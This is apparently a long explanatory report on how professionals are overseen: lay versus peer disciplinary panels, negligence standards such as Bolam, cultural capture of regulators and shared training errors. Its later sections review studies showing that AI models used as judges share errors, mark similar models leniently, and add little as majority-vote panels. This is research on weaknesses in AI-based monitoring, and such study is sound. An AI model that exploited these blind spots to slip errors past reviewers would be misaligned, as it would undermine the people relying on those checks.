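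Lawyers in England and Wales lost some control over their own regulation at about the same time. The Law Society represented solicitors and regulated them, and clients said it handled complaints badly. In 2004, a government-commissioned review by Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed separating the two jobs and putting a new regulator above the professional bodies. Parliament adopted the main ideas in the Legal Services Act 2007. The Solicitors Regulation Authority took over regulation from the Law Society, and the Act created the Legal Services Board, which must have a lay chair and a lay majority.

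Solicitors already had a separate tribunal for serious cases, dating from the Solicitors Act 1974, according to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *SDT Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### Appeals against lenient decisions

The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees ten British regulators of health professionals and social workers. The regulators must send it their disciplinary panels' final decisions. If the PSA thinks a decision doesn't adequately protect the public, public confidence or professional standards, it can take the case to court. Lawyers call this its Section 29 power, after the section of the 2002 Act that created it.

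The Professional Standards Authority's *Appealing fitness to practise decisions* reports how many cases reached each stage of this process. In 2024/25, the PSA received 2,230 decisions. It closed 621 without a review because the panel had already struck the professional off, suspended them indefinitely or refused to let them back on the register. It closed another 340 as low risk. It carried out 1,216 initial reviews and 70 detailed ones, and took 21 cases to court, fewer than 1% of the decisions received.

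Courts and regulators usually agreed with the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) in the cases it pursued. Of the 28 appeals that finished that year, 26 succeeded or were settled. In 17 of those 26, the professional received a new sanction, and nine of the 17 were struck off. The remaining nine cases went back to a panel. In 2025/26, the PSA received 2,213 decisions and lodged 35 appeals. Twenty-four appeals finished, and 21 of them succeeded or were settled.

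A success rate of around 90% suggests that the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) chooses its cases carefully, but it doesn't show how many of the other decisions were too lenient. The PSA says in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* that regulators handle most cases to a high standard.

In one successful appeal, two women who didn't know each other had given similar accounts of the behaviour of a doctor they saw in different emergency departments. The panel considered each account separately and found the allegations not proved. The High Court ruled that the panel had used the wrong test for deciding whether one account could support the other, and sent the case to a new panel. The PSA had found the error in the panel's reasoning without examining a patient or interviewing a witness.

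Judges don't always agree that a sanction is too light. In *GMC v Gilbert* (2026), the GMC and the PSA wanted the courts to strike off a consultant whom a tribunal had suspended for eight months. A High Court judge raised the suspension to twelve months with a review, and the Court of Appeal refused to go further, according to Capsticks' *Professional Standards Authority update* (2026).

The PSA's biggest limitation is that it reviews only cases that reached a panel, so it doesn't see the decision when case examiners close a valid complaint. It works mainly from what the panel wrote, and asked for the case papers only 109 times in 2024/25. The Legal Services Board has no equivalent power over individual cases against lawyers.

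American patients have even less protection. A disciplined doctor can appeal to a state court, which may throw out the penalty but can't increase it. Lenient orders can occasionally be challenged. Tennessee's health department persuaded a court to overturn one against a nurse who had prescribed very large amounts of opioids, and a new panel later revoked her advanced licence. But that took four years and happened because another state agency decided to fight the board.

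### Do outsiders change the results?

Allensworth and Gallagher compared five years of disciplinary cases in Tennessee with two years of British tribunal cases. They called a sanction severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, even temporarily. Tennessee doctors who retired or gave up their licences under a settlement therefore counted as severely sanctioned. They say this understates how lenient the American system is.

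| Measure | Tennessee | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Cases ending in a severe sanction | 56% of 264 | 88% of 218 |
| Severe sanctions in sexual misconduct cases | 67% | 95% |
| Severe sanctions in fraud cases | 63% | 89% |
| Complaints received, 2018 | 1 for every 7 doctors | 1 for every 30 doctors |
| Doctors given a serious penalty, 2018 | 1 in 535 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Serious penalties as a share of complaints, 2018 | 1.3% | 2.3% |

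The British tribunals were clearly harsher than Tennessee on the doctors who came before them, except when doctors had misused drugs or alcohol themselves. Tennessee imposed more severe sanctions in those cases, but there were only 15 in total.

However, Tennessee gave serious penalties to more than twice as large a share of its doctors as Britain did. Allensworth and Gallagher think this is because misconduct is more common there, since American doctors can make more money from selling prescriptions or performing unnecessary surgery. That's plausible, but nobody knows the true rate of misconduct in either place. Also, the British tribunals hear only cases that two examiners have already judged serious, so a larger share of their cases would end in severe sanctions even if they were no stricter than Tennessee's board.

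Even if the British system is stricter, its lay members may not be the reason. Britain also introduced pay, training, detailed guidance and a separate tribunal, and lay members don't always hold the majority on its panels. Allensworth and Gallagher compare Lapaglia's case with that of Katy McAllister, a British doctor who had given prescription drugs to a friend who then died. She went before six panels, three of which had a majority of doctors, and was eventually struck off.

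A better test would compare the British panels that have a majority of doctors with those that don't. Both kinds follow the same guidance, so a difference in their decisions would be easier to attribute to their members, as long as neither kind tends to get harder cases. Allensworth and Gallagher don't make this comparison.

In the most direct American study, Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen (2010) could not show a strong effect of medical boards' share of public members on how many doctors they disciplined. Staffing and funding were among the few factors associated with higher rates of discipline. Other researchers have linked the presence of non-physicians to more severe discipline, but that correlation could arise because states that worry about bad doctors both appoint more non-physicians and punish more doctors.

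Allensworth and Gallagher reply that Law and Hansen could compare only boards with doctor majorities, so the study can't show what would happen if outsiders were in charge. That's a fair defence of the British model, but it doesn't support the more common American reform of adding a public member or two.

States have mostly made small changes of this kind. *Public Members*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, reports that in the early 2000s Virginia's board went from two public members out of 17 to four out of 18, and only California, Michigan and Rhode Island gave the public more than a third of the seats. *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards* (Wojcieszak, 2021) found that by 2021 nearly half of state medical boards gave public members at least a quarter of the votes. More than half of those members had no measurable medical background, including in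 patient safety.

Lay members who know little about medicine have good reason to defer to the doctors beside them. Some also identify more with the profession the longer they serve. In the earlier worked example, deferring half the time tripled the share of errors an outsider missed. If real lay members behave like this, adding a few of them would have little effect on discipline, which is roughly what Law and Hansen found.

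Boards run by doctors also discipline doctors at very different rates. Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* found that Ohio's rate was almost 11 times that of neighbouring Indiana. Doctors control both boards, so professional control can't explain the gap. However, the ranking measures how often boards act, and a board could have a high rate because its state has more bad doctors.

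### The case for peers

Doctors who serve on boards reject the idea that they are there to protect colleagues. "We're not there to represent physicians," a retired urologist on Indiana's licensing board told American Medical News (2004). They argue that it takes a doctor to recognise bad medicine, and that good doctors have reason to want bad ones removed, because a surgeon who harms patients damages the reputation of every other surgeon. Allensworth and Gallagher admit they find it hard to explain why boards protect predatory doctors when the profession has so much to lose.

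Some evidence suggests that peers can be strict. One study found that lawyers often received harsher punishments for misconduct in their work than doctors or accountants, even though outsiders have less say in disciplining lawyers than in disciplining doctors. Allensworth and Gallagher attribute this to legal training, which teaches people to apply rules and to expect that some witnesses will lie. If they're right, a medical board might gain more from adding a lawyer than from adding another member of the public.

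They also answer the argument from expertise. Their proposed American tribunal would keep one member of the profession on each three-person panel, and either side could call expert witnesses. Most disciplinary cases also involve conduct that people without medical training can recognize as wrong, such as selling prescriptions or having sex with patients.

Adding outsiders is a good answer for the cases that boards usually hear, where the difficulty is getting the facts and being willing to act on them. But boards rarely deal with ordinary incompetence, so the evidence from Tennessee and Britain is little help in predicting how well outsiders would judge it. Suppose a doctor misses a diagnosis after relying on a plausible but mistaken AI summary. The lay member and the lawyer will probably have to ask the doctor on the panel or an expert witness whether a competent doctor would have noticed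 the mistake, and both of them learned medicine in much the same way as the doctor they are judging.

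## How does shared training limit what overseers notice?

People learn their profession's way of judging through schooling, examinations, apprenticeship and daily practice, which together make up their professional formation. This formation qualifies a doctor to assess another doctor's work. It can also lead to shared error, where the checker accepts the professional's mistake, even if the checker has no stake in the result.

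### How colleagues come to share mistakes

In the simplest case, overseers miss a mistake because they were taught the same thing as the professionals they review. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons learned to treat breast cancer with a radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. As Peters recounts in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (2024), cancer specialists were so sure of its benefits that they prevented clinical trials for decades. When researchers ran the trials, women who had less drastic surgery lived just as long. A surgeon reviewing a colleague's radical mastectomy in 1950 might have noticed careless technique, but would probably not have questioned the operation itself.

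Training also teaches professionals what counts as evidence. Surgeons could point to patients who had survived the operation, but without a comparison group they couldn't tell whether those patients had needed it. A reviewer who trusted the same kind of evidence would have found their reasoning sound. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes a similar problem in bank supervision. Regulators had to decide whether banks could use statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. The old rules were obviously crude, since they treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan. The theory behind the models had received little practical testing, but famous economists supported it, and regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics had little else to judge it by.

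Deference to senior or specialist colleagues can spread one person's mistake through a committee. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a Dutch hospital's review committee reassess the records of 50 patients who had died, without seeing its earlier verdicts. One specialist studied each record and presented it to the others. When the same specialist presented the case both times, the committee gave the same answer on whether the harm was preventable in 10 of 12 cases. (The paper prints 57% agreement for this group, but its other figures give 10 of 12.) When a different specialist presented it, the answers matched in only 5 of 11. These groups are very small, and the presenter also chose which facts the others heard, so the difference may reflect a lack of independent evidence as much as deference.

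Deference can also stop a correct objection from having any effect. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. Kwak recounts that the Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and the Fed's policy didn't change. Rajan was a leading finance scholar, so conventional training in finance didn't prevent everyone from seeing the problem.

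Overseers may sympathise with people whose position they once held or can easily imagine holding. Weiss and Richman point out in *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* that hospital reviewers may have to make a decision that could end the career of a classmate or friend.

Something similar may have happened at the SEC, the US securities regulator, after the 2008 financial crisis. Its lawyers were investigating Abacus, a mortgage investment that Goldman Sachs had sold. James Kidney, a veteran lawyer there, wanted to pursue the bank's senior executives, but his colleagues disagreed. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, points to an email in which Reid Muoio, who led the team investigating such products, described the people the agency charges as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak reads this as sympathy for a whole category of defendants who seemed much like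 the lawyers themselves. But this is only one email, and Kwak accepts that the SEC might have lost the broader case Kidney wanted to bring.

### The law measures professionals against their peers

Negligence law makes some of this deference official. In 1954 John Bolam, a patient at Friern Hospital in London, suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctor had not given him a drug to relax his muscles, and doctors disagreed about whether to use one. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". The jury found for the hospital.

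Under the Bolam test, a doctor can win even if most experts would have acted differently, as long as a respectable minority would have done the same. This protects reasonable disagreement and stops judges from choosing between schools of medical thought they don't understand. But it also lets doctors who share a mistake defend each other by testifying that they would have done the same.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho suffered severe brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital. A doctor had negligently failed to come when called, but she said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords held that a court need not accept expert opinion that has no logical basis, and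 that experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. They ruled against the family, and added that a judge would very seldom be right to reject the genuine view of a competent expert.

Judges have been more willing to reject common practices in their own profession. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), which the Lords discussed in *Bolitho*, a lender's solicitors in Hong Kong paid the loan money to another solicitor in return for his promise to deliver the property documents. That solicitor disappeared with the money. Nearly every firm in Hong Kong completed deals this way, but the Privy Council in London held that the lender's solicitors were negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. The judges understood the work, but they had never relied on the Hong Kong practice.

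American courts traditionally gave doctors even more protection, because they treated customary practice as the standard of care. Most other defendants can't rely on custom in this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

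According to Peters, courts defended the exception for doctors by arguing that juries can't judge medicine and that doctors can be trusted to put patients first. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". University physicians told Peters that it was legally safer to "stay in the pack", even when that meant using discredited treatments.

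States have been moving away from the custom rule. Peters found that by 2000 about 40% of them had moved towards asking what a reasonable physician would do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a new standard based on the care that a doctor's peers regard as competent. The draft that Peters discusses adds that "it should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care". But Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

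The new standard helps when doctors know their usual practice is poor, for example because they are rushed, but much less when they believe a bad practice is good. Peters cites radical mastectomy to argue for reform, but surgeons at the time regarded the operation as competent care, so the new standard would probably have protected them too.

### If most professionals stop checking the AI

The most detailed English guidance on this question comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges.

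The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's current guidance gives failing to check AI output for errors and biases as an example of a lack of reasonable care, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*. Professionals who don't understand their tool well enough also risk liability. But Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that courts will use expert evidence to help decide what reasonable care requires for a particular task. The Bolam test will probably remain central in medical cases.

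Suppose in a few years most radiologists accept an AI tool's "no tumour" result without looking at the scan. A patient whose tumour the tool missed sues the radiologist, and the radiologist's expert truthfully testifies that responsible colleagues work the same way. Under Bolam the patient loses, unless the judge decides the practice has no logical basis. An American court that follows custom would probably reach the same result. Under the new American standard, the patient would need evidence that radiologists themselves regard skipping the check as incompetent. That may be hard to find if they have stopped checking, especially if they have also lost some of their skill at reading scans.

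Bolitho lets the judge intervene, and the outcome should depend on why radiologists stopped checking. If good trials show that the tool misses fewer tumours than people do, and that a second look rarely catches the ones it misses, skipping the check may be sensible. If radiologists stopped because nothing seemed to go wrong, the practice has a much weaker basis. They may not have noticed the missed tumours, since some of those patients would have gone to other hospitals or died of something else first.

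The law may also push professionals towards the same tools. The taskforce suggests that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an effective AI system, and the Law Gazette reports that the same could apply to lawyers. Such liability makes sense if the tool prevents more errors than it causes. But as more professionals adopt the tool, it becomes harder to find an expert who can judge a case without habits formed by using it.

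If a court decides that a doctor reasonably relied on the AI, the negligence claim against the doctor fails, even though the output was wrong. Clyde & Co suggests that patients may then turn to the developer, but current product liability law may not cover a chatbot because it isn't part of a physical product.

### How often doctors agree about each other's work

Doctors often disagree when they review the same case, which suggests that shared training doesn't make them all think alike. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) asked 30 American and Canadian physicians to review 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital. The reviewers rated on a six-point scale whether medical care had caused the problem, and a rating of four or more counted as an adverse event.

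One reviewer found adverse events in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. The reviewers did not unanimously blame the care in any case. The median agreement between pairs of reviewers was 0.26 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other studies have found similar problems. Klein and colleagues' committee was fairly consistent about whether medical care had harmed a patient (kappa 0.64) but much less consistent about whether the harm was preventable (0.32), which is closer to what a disciplinary panel needs to know. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, German doctors who reviewed assessments of people's ability to work reached a reliability of 0.39 on the main question.

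These results count against a strong version of the shared-error theory, because people with the same degree don't always make the same judgements. But agreement studies can't measure how often everyone is wrong together. Forster and colleagues had no independent record of which cases really were adverse events, so they inferred the truth from the pattern of ratings, using a statistical model that assumes reviewers' errors are independent. If all 30 physicians had learned the same wrong idea, the model would have counted their agreement as evidence that they were right.

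The same assumption underlies the paper's estimate that a case is at least 95% likely to be an adverse event if all three reviewers call it one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every reviewer gets the same 10% of cases wrong because of something they were all taught, and that each independently gets 20% of the other cases wrong. A single reviewer is then wrong in 28% of cases, a majority of three in about 19%, and a majority of nine in about 12%. Even a huge panel can't get below 10%. When all three reviewers agree, they are wrong about 19% of the time. Without the shared mistake, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

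Discussion doesn't necessarily help either. In an earlier study cited by Klein and colleagues, pairs of physicians discussed their disagreements about a record and then rated it again. Agreement rose within pairs, but agreement between physicians in different pairs barely changed, rising from 0.36 to 0.40. An oversight panel that reaches consensus through discussion may feel more certain without being more accurate.

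The best evidence here that training itself shapes these judgements comes from *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), in which geriatricians and nurse practitioners who specialised in older people reviewed the records of 313 frail patients. The researchers randomly assigned some records to two geriatricians, some to two nurse practitioners and some to one of each. They found systematic differences linked to the reviewers' training. The study can't establish which profession judged better, but it shows that two doctors can agree partly because of their shared training.

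### When the outcome changes the verdict

Reviewers can also share a bias that has little to do with medicine. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practising anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which something had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the patient's injury, making temporary injuries permanent and permanent ones temporary. They randomly divided the two versions between two sets of cases, and the reviewers didn't know the purpose of the study.

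The share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. Injury severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs, although the doctors had done the same things in both versions.

Adding lay members probably wouldn't remove outcome bias. Participants in Baron and Hershey's (1988) experiments rated the same decision as better thought out when it turned out well, even though those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't matter. A better remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers, as a commentary published on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, recommends for diagnostic mistakes.

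The bias matters for AI because careless reliance on a tool that is usually right will usually do no harm. A reviewer who sees that a doctor accepted an AI answer unchecked and that the patient recovered will tend to approve. The same habit will look much worse in the rare case where the patient dies. An overseer who judges by results will therefore miss most of the carelessness and may be too harsh on the few professionals who were unlucky.

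### Cultural capture in finance

Economists have traditionally explained weak regulation by self-interest, with an industry capturing its regulator through money, political pressure or the prospect of a well-paid job. Kwak argues that an industry can get the same result without offering the regulator anything, and calls this cultural capture. Regulators are more likely to accept a position if it comes from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially.

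Laboratory experiments support each part of the theory. People give more money to members of their own group, even when researchers assign the groups at random. In a bargaining game, players made better offers to opponents labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels did not depend on quiz scores. People also cooperate more when others can see what they do.

Kwak's evidence from regulation is weaker. In 2010, staff setting up the new US consumer finance agency visited a large bank. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. That person, who worked for the agency that supervised the bank, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Regulators also spent far more time with the industry than with its critics. Early in 2011, the head of the US derivatives regulator estimated that at least 90% of the agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months had been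 with larger institutions or corporations.

Kwak admits that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a policy. Many regulators may have found the academic case for free markets convincing. Presidents appointed officials who already favoured deregulation, and the prospect of a job in banking gave some regulators a financial motive. Human sociability alone also can't explain why regulation became looser in some decades than in others. Kwak argues that regulators came to rely more on status and trust because finance became more complex and better paid.

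He contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment and seem less inclined to side with industry. But the agencies also have different jobs. Before 2010, no federal bank regulator had consumer protection as its main task, so the regulators' staff could have neglected consumers without identifying with bankers.

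Cultural capture therefore plausibly contributed to the failures before 2008, but nobody has shown how large its effect was. Kwak himself thinks it has become less common, according to ProMarket. The Conversation's *Banking tail often wags the Fed's regulatory dog* argues that some cultural capture is unavoidable because supervisors have to work closely with bankers to match their expertise.

### When shared training helps

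The law professor Claudia Haupt makes the best case for shared training in *Artificial Professional Advice*. She describes professionals as members of knowledge communities, groups that share a body of knowledge and ways of applying it. Patients can rely on a doctor's advice because the doctor has learned methods that other doctors also use and can criticise. A licence shows the patient that the doctor has learned those methods.

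On this view, common training makes peer review possible. If every doctor used their own method, a reviewer would have no standard for identifying mistakes. Haupt applies the same point to AI, arguing that supervising a tool is useful only if the supervisor is qualified to do it, and that a medical licence alone doesn't guarantee this.

Shared methods make advice reliable only if the methods work. Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, cites the judge Richard Posner's example of medicine in medieval Italy, a highly prestigious profession that had no real therapeutic knowledge. Its members could presumably still have reviewed each other's work quite consistently.

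Whether shared training helps a reviewer catch an error depends largely on where the error comes from. Suppose an AI summary recommends a drug that is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. If most doctors learned about that danger, a medical reviewer who reads the summary has a good chance of catching the mistake, and a lay member has almost none. Now suppose the summary repeats advice that new research has overturned but most doctors still follow. The medical reviewer will probably approve it, and so will a second medical reviewer.

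Professions can correct the second kind of error, but only with results that don't depend on their own opinion. An anaesthetist learns within minutes that a patient has stopped breathing, but surgeons needed years of follow-up and a comparison group to learn that radical mastectomy was unnecessary, and for decades they refused to collect that evidence.

A reviewer with different training can sometimes raise the question sooner. The researchers who compared geriatricians with nurse practitioners recommended adjusting for the bias that came from each reviewer's profession. This adjustment makes sense for producing consistent scores, but it could hide mistakes that only one of the professions was trained to see. An oversight body looking for shared error should therefore first examine the cases on which the two professions disagree.

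## What happens when professionals and their overseers use the same AI models?

AI can lead a professional and an overseer into the same mistake even if they have no common interests and never trained together. This happens most simply when both consult the same model. For example, a doctor might ask a model whether two drugs are safe together and be wrongly told that they are. If the patient complains, the medical board's reviewer might ask the same model and get the same answer. The reviewer could use another company's model, but it may get the same questions wrong. And if the doctor and the reviewer both learned to practise with AI, they may lack the skill to notice the mistake without it.

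A shared model weakens the check, but clients may still be better off. In the earlier worked example, a professional working without AI made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a peer missed 38 of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both now follow a model that is wrong in 30 of the 1,000 cases. In the other cases, the professional errs 2% of the time and the peer 1%, independently of each other. The professional now makes about 49 errors, and the peer misses about 30. The peer catches only 39% of the errors, down from 62%, but about 30 errors get through instead of 38.

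If the model is wrong in 40 cases, the professional makes about 59 errors, still far fewer than 100. But the peer misses 40 of them, so slightly more errors get through than without AI. The number that get through therefore depends heavily on how often models are wrong in the same cases and how readily people accept their wrong answers.

### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions,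 most of which had ten options. On those questions, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

Random choice is a weak comparison because exam writers make some wrong options tempting, so two human students would probably also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. But the overlap was also larger between more accurate models, including models with different developers and designs. Some of that increase may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that correctly answer a mis-marked question would count as sharing an error.

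The same researchers then used the best model from each company to mark the others' answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A regulator that checks work with an outdated model could therefore miss a professional's errors and object to good work done with a newer model.

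In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model it judged. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracy, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

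AI models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this was because the models most like a good judge also tend to be accurate. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

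Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. They couldn't show that similarity causes lenient marking, because they would need a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, but both studies found that errors overlapped more among better models, which is a reason not to assume that progress will make models' errors more independent.

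### Does it help to use a different supplier?

An oversight body might try to avoid shared errors by choosing a model from a different family than the one its professionals use. Gorbett and colleagues, whose formula for shared error appeared earlier, tested this with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families. They had pairs of models judge whether the same fixed claims were true and counted how often both accepted a false one.

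They read most of these verdicts from the models' internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. One type, the mass-mean probe, compares a model's activity with its average activity on true and on false claims. The other uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting cases into two groups.

| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False claims both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
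| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation between their errors, but it barely changed how often both were wrong. One reason is that correlation produced only about half of the shared errors. The rest would be expected by chance, because the models were wrong on roughly a fifth of the false claims. With mass-mean probes, among families with more than one model in the study, chance accounted for shared errors on 4.9% of false claims within families and 5.1% across them. Correlation accounted for another 4.9% within families and 3.8% across them. The other reason is that two families had only one model each, which could appear only in mixed pairs. Those two models were less accurate,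 so they raised the mixed pairs' error rate.

This result may not carry over to better models. If two models each err on only 2% of claims, they would both err on the same claim by chance 0.04% of the time, and a correlation of 0.36 between their errors would add about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 would then remove about a quarter of the shared errors, compared with less than a tenth in the experiment.

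Even so, the supplier's name is a poor guide to how often two models will both accept a false claim. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair, so an oversight body would learn much more by testing the particular models it plans to use. On average, the less accurate model in a pair disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

Testing whether two models share errors normally requires known answers, which a regulator may not have. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether one number is smaller than another and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth.

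### How many votes is a panel of models worth?

Another option is to ask several models and take a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

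To estimate how much independent information the panel provided, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. When errors are correlated, averaging k judges reduces random variation only as much as averaging this smaller number of independent judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

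The majority vote of a panel of nine AI models was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tasks, the best model beat the panel. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs of sentences, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

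Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three tasks, about twice as many as the AI panel. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whichever one most human annotators had chosen. If most annotators shared a misconception, a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

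A panel of AI judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single judge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that replacing one of seven AI judges with the result of a separate verification step made the panel more accurate, without clearly changing its effective number of independent votes. All the gains came in cases where the vote was close. A single check of a different kind may therefore help more than expected from the panel's overall correlation.

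These experiments use fixed questions so that researchers know the right answer and can ask each model separately. Professional work differs in ways that could make shared errors more or less common. A reviewer usually sees the professional's finished work, which may include text that a similar model wrote, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may overlap more in that situation. Many professional mistakes are also omissions, which a test of true and false claims doesn't cover. But checking can be much easier than producing the work. Even if two models both misremember a court case, a checker that looks it up in a database will find the error. The correlations are a good reason to distrust agreement between models, but a medical board can't use them to work out what share of doctors' errors it will miss.

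### Do professionals notice when the AI is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence should lead a person to reject it. It determines how far professionals and their overseers repeat a model's mistakes. Most of the recent experiments on it involve doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers, so the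 effect in a real clinic may be much smaller.

People who use AI can also miss what it misses. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but the result is worrying for anyone who reviews a case file from an AI summary, because nothing in the summary shows that a fact is missing.

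AI training may not be enough to keep professionals from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because all of the doctors had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

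Citations can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI helped them correct 110 wrong answers but also led them to abandon 23 right ones.

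The doctors also rated whether the sources supported the AI's answer. When the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases where one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so the doctors may have been less sure of their answers in those 23 cases. Still, a regulator that asks a doctor to justify following the AI may receive the same citation that persuaded the doctor.

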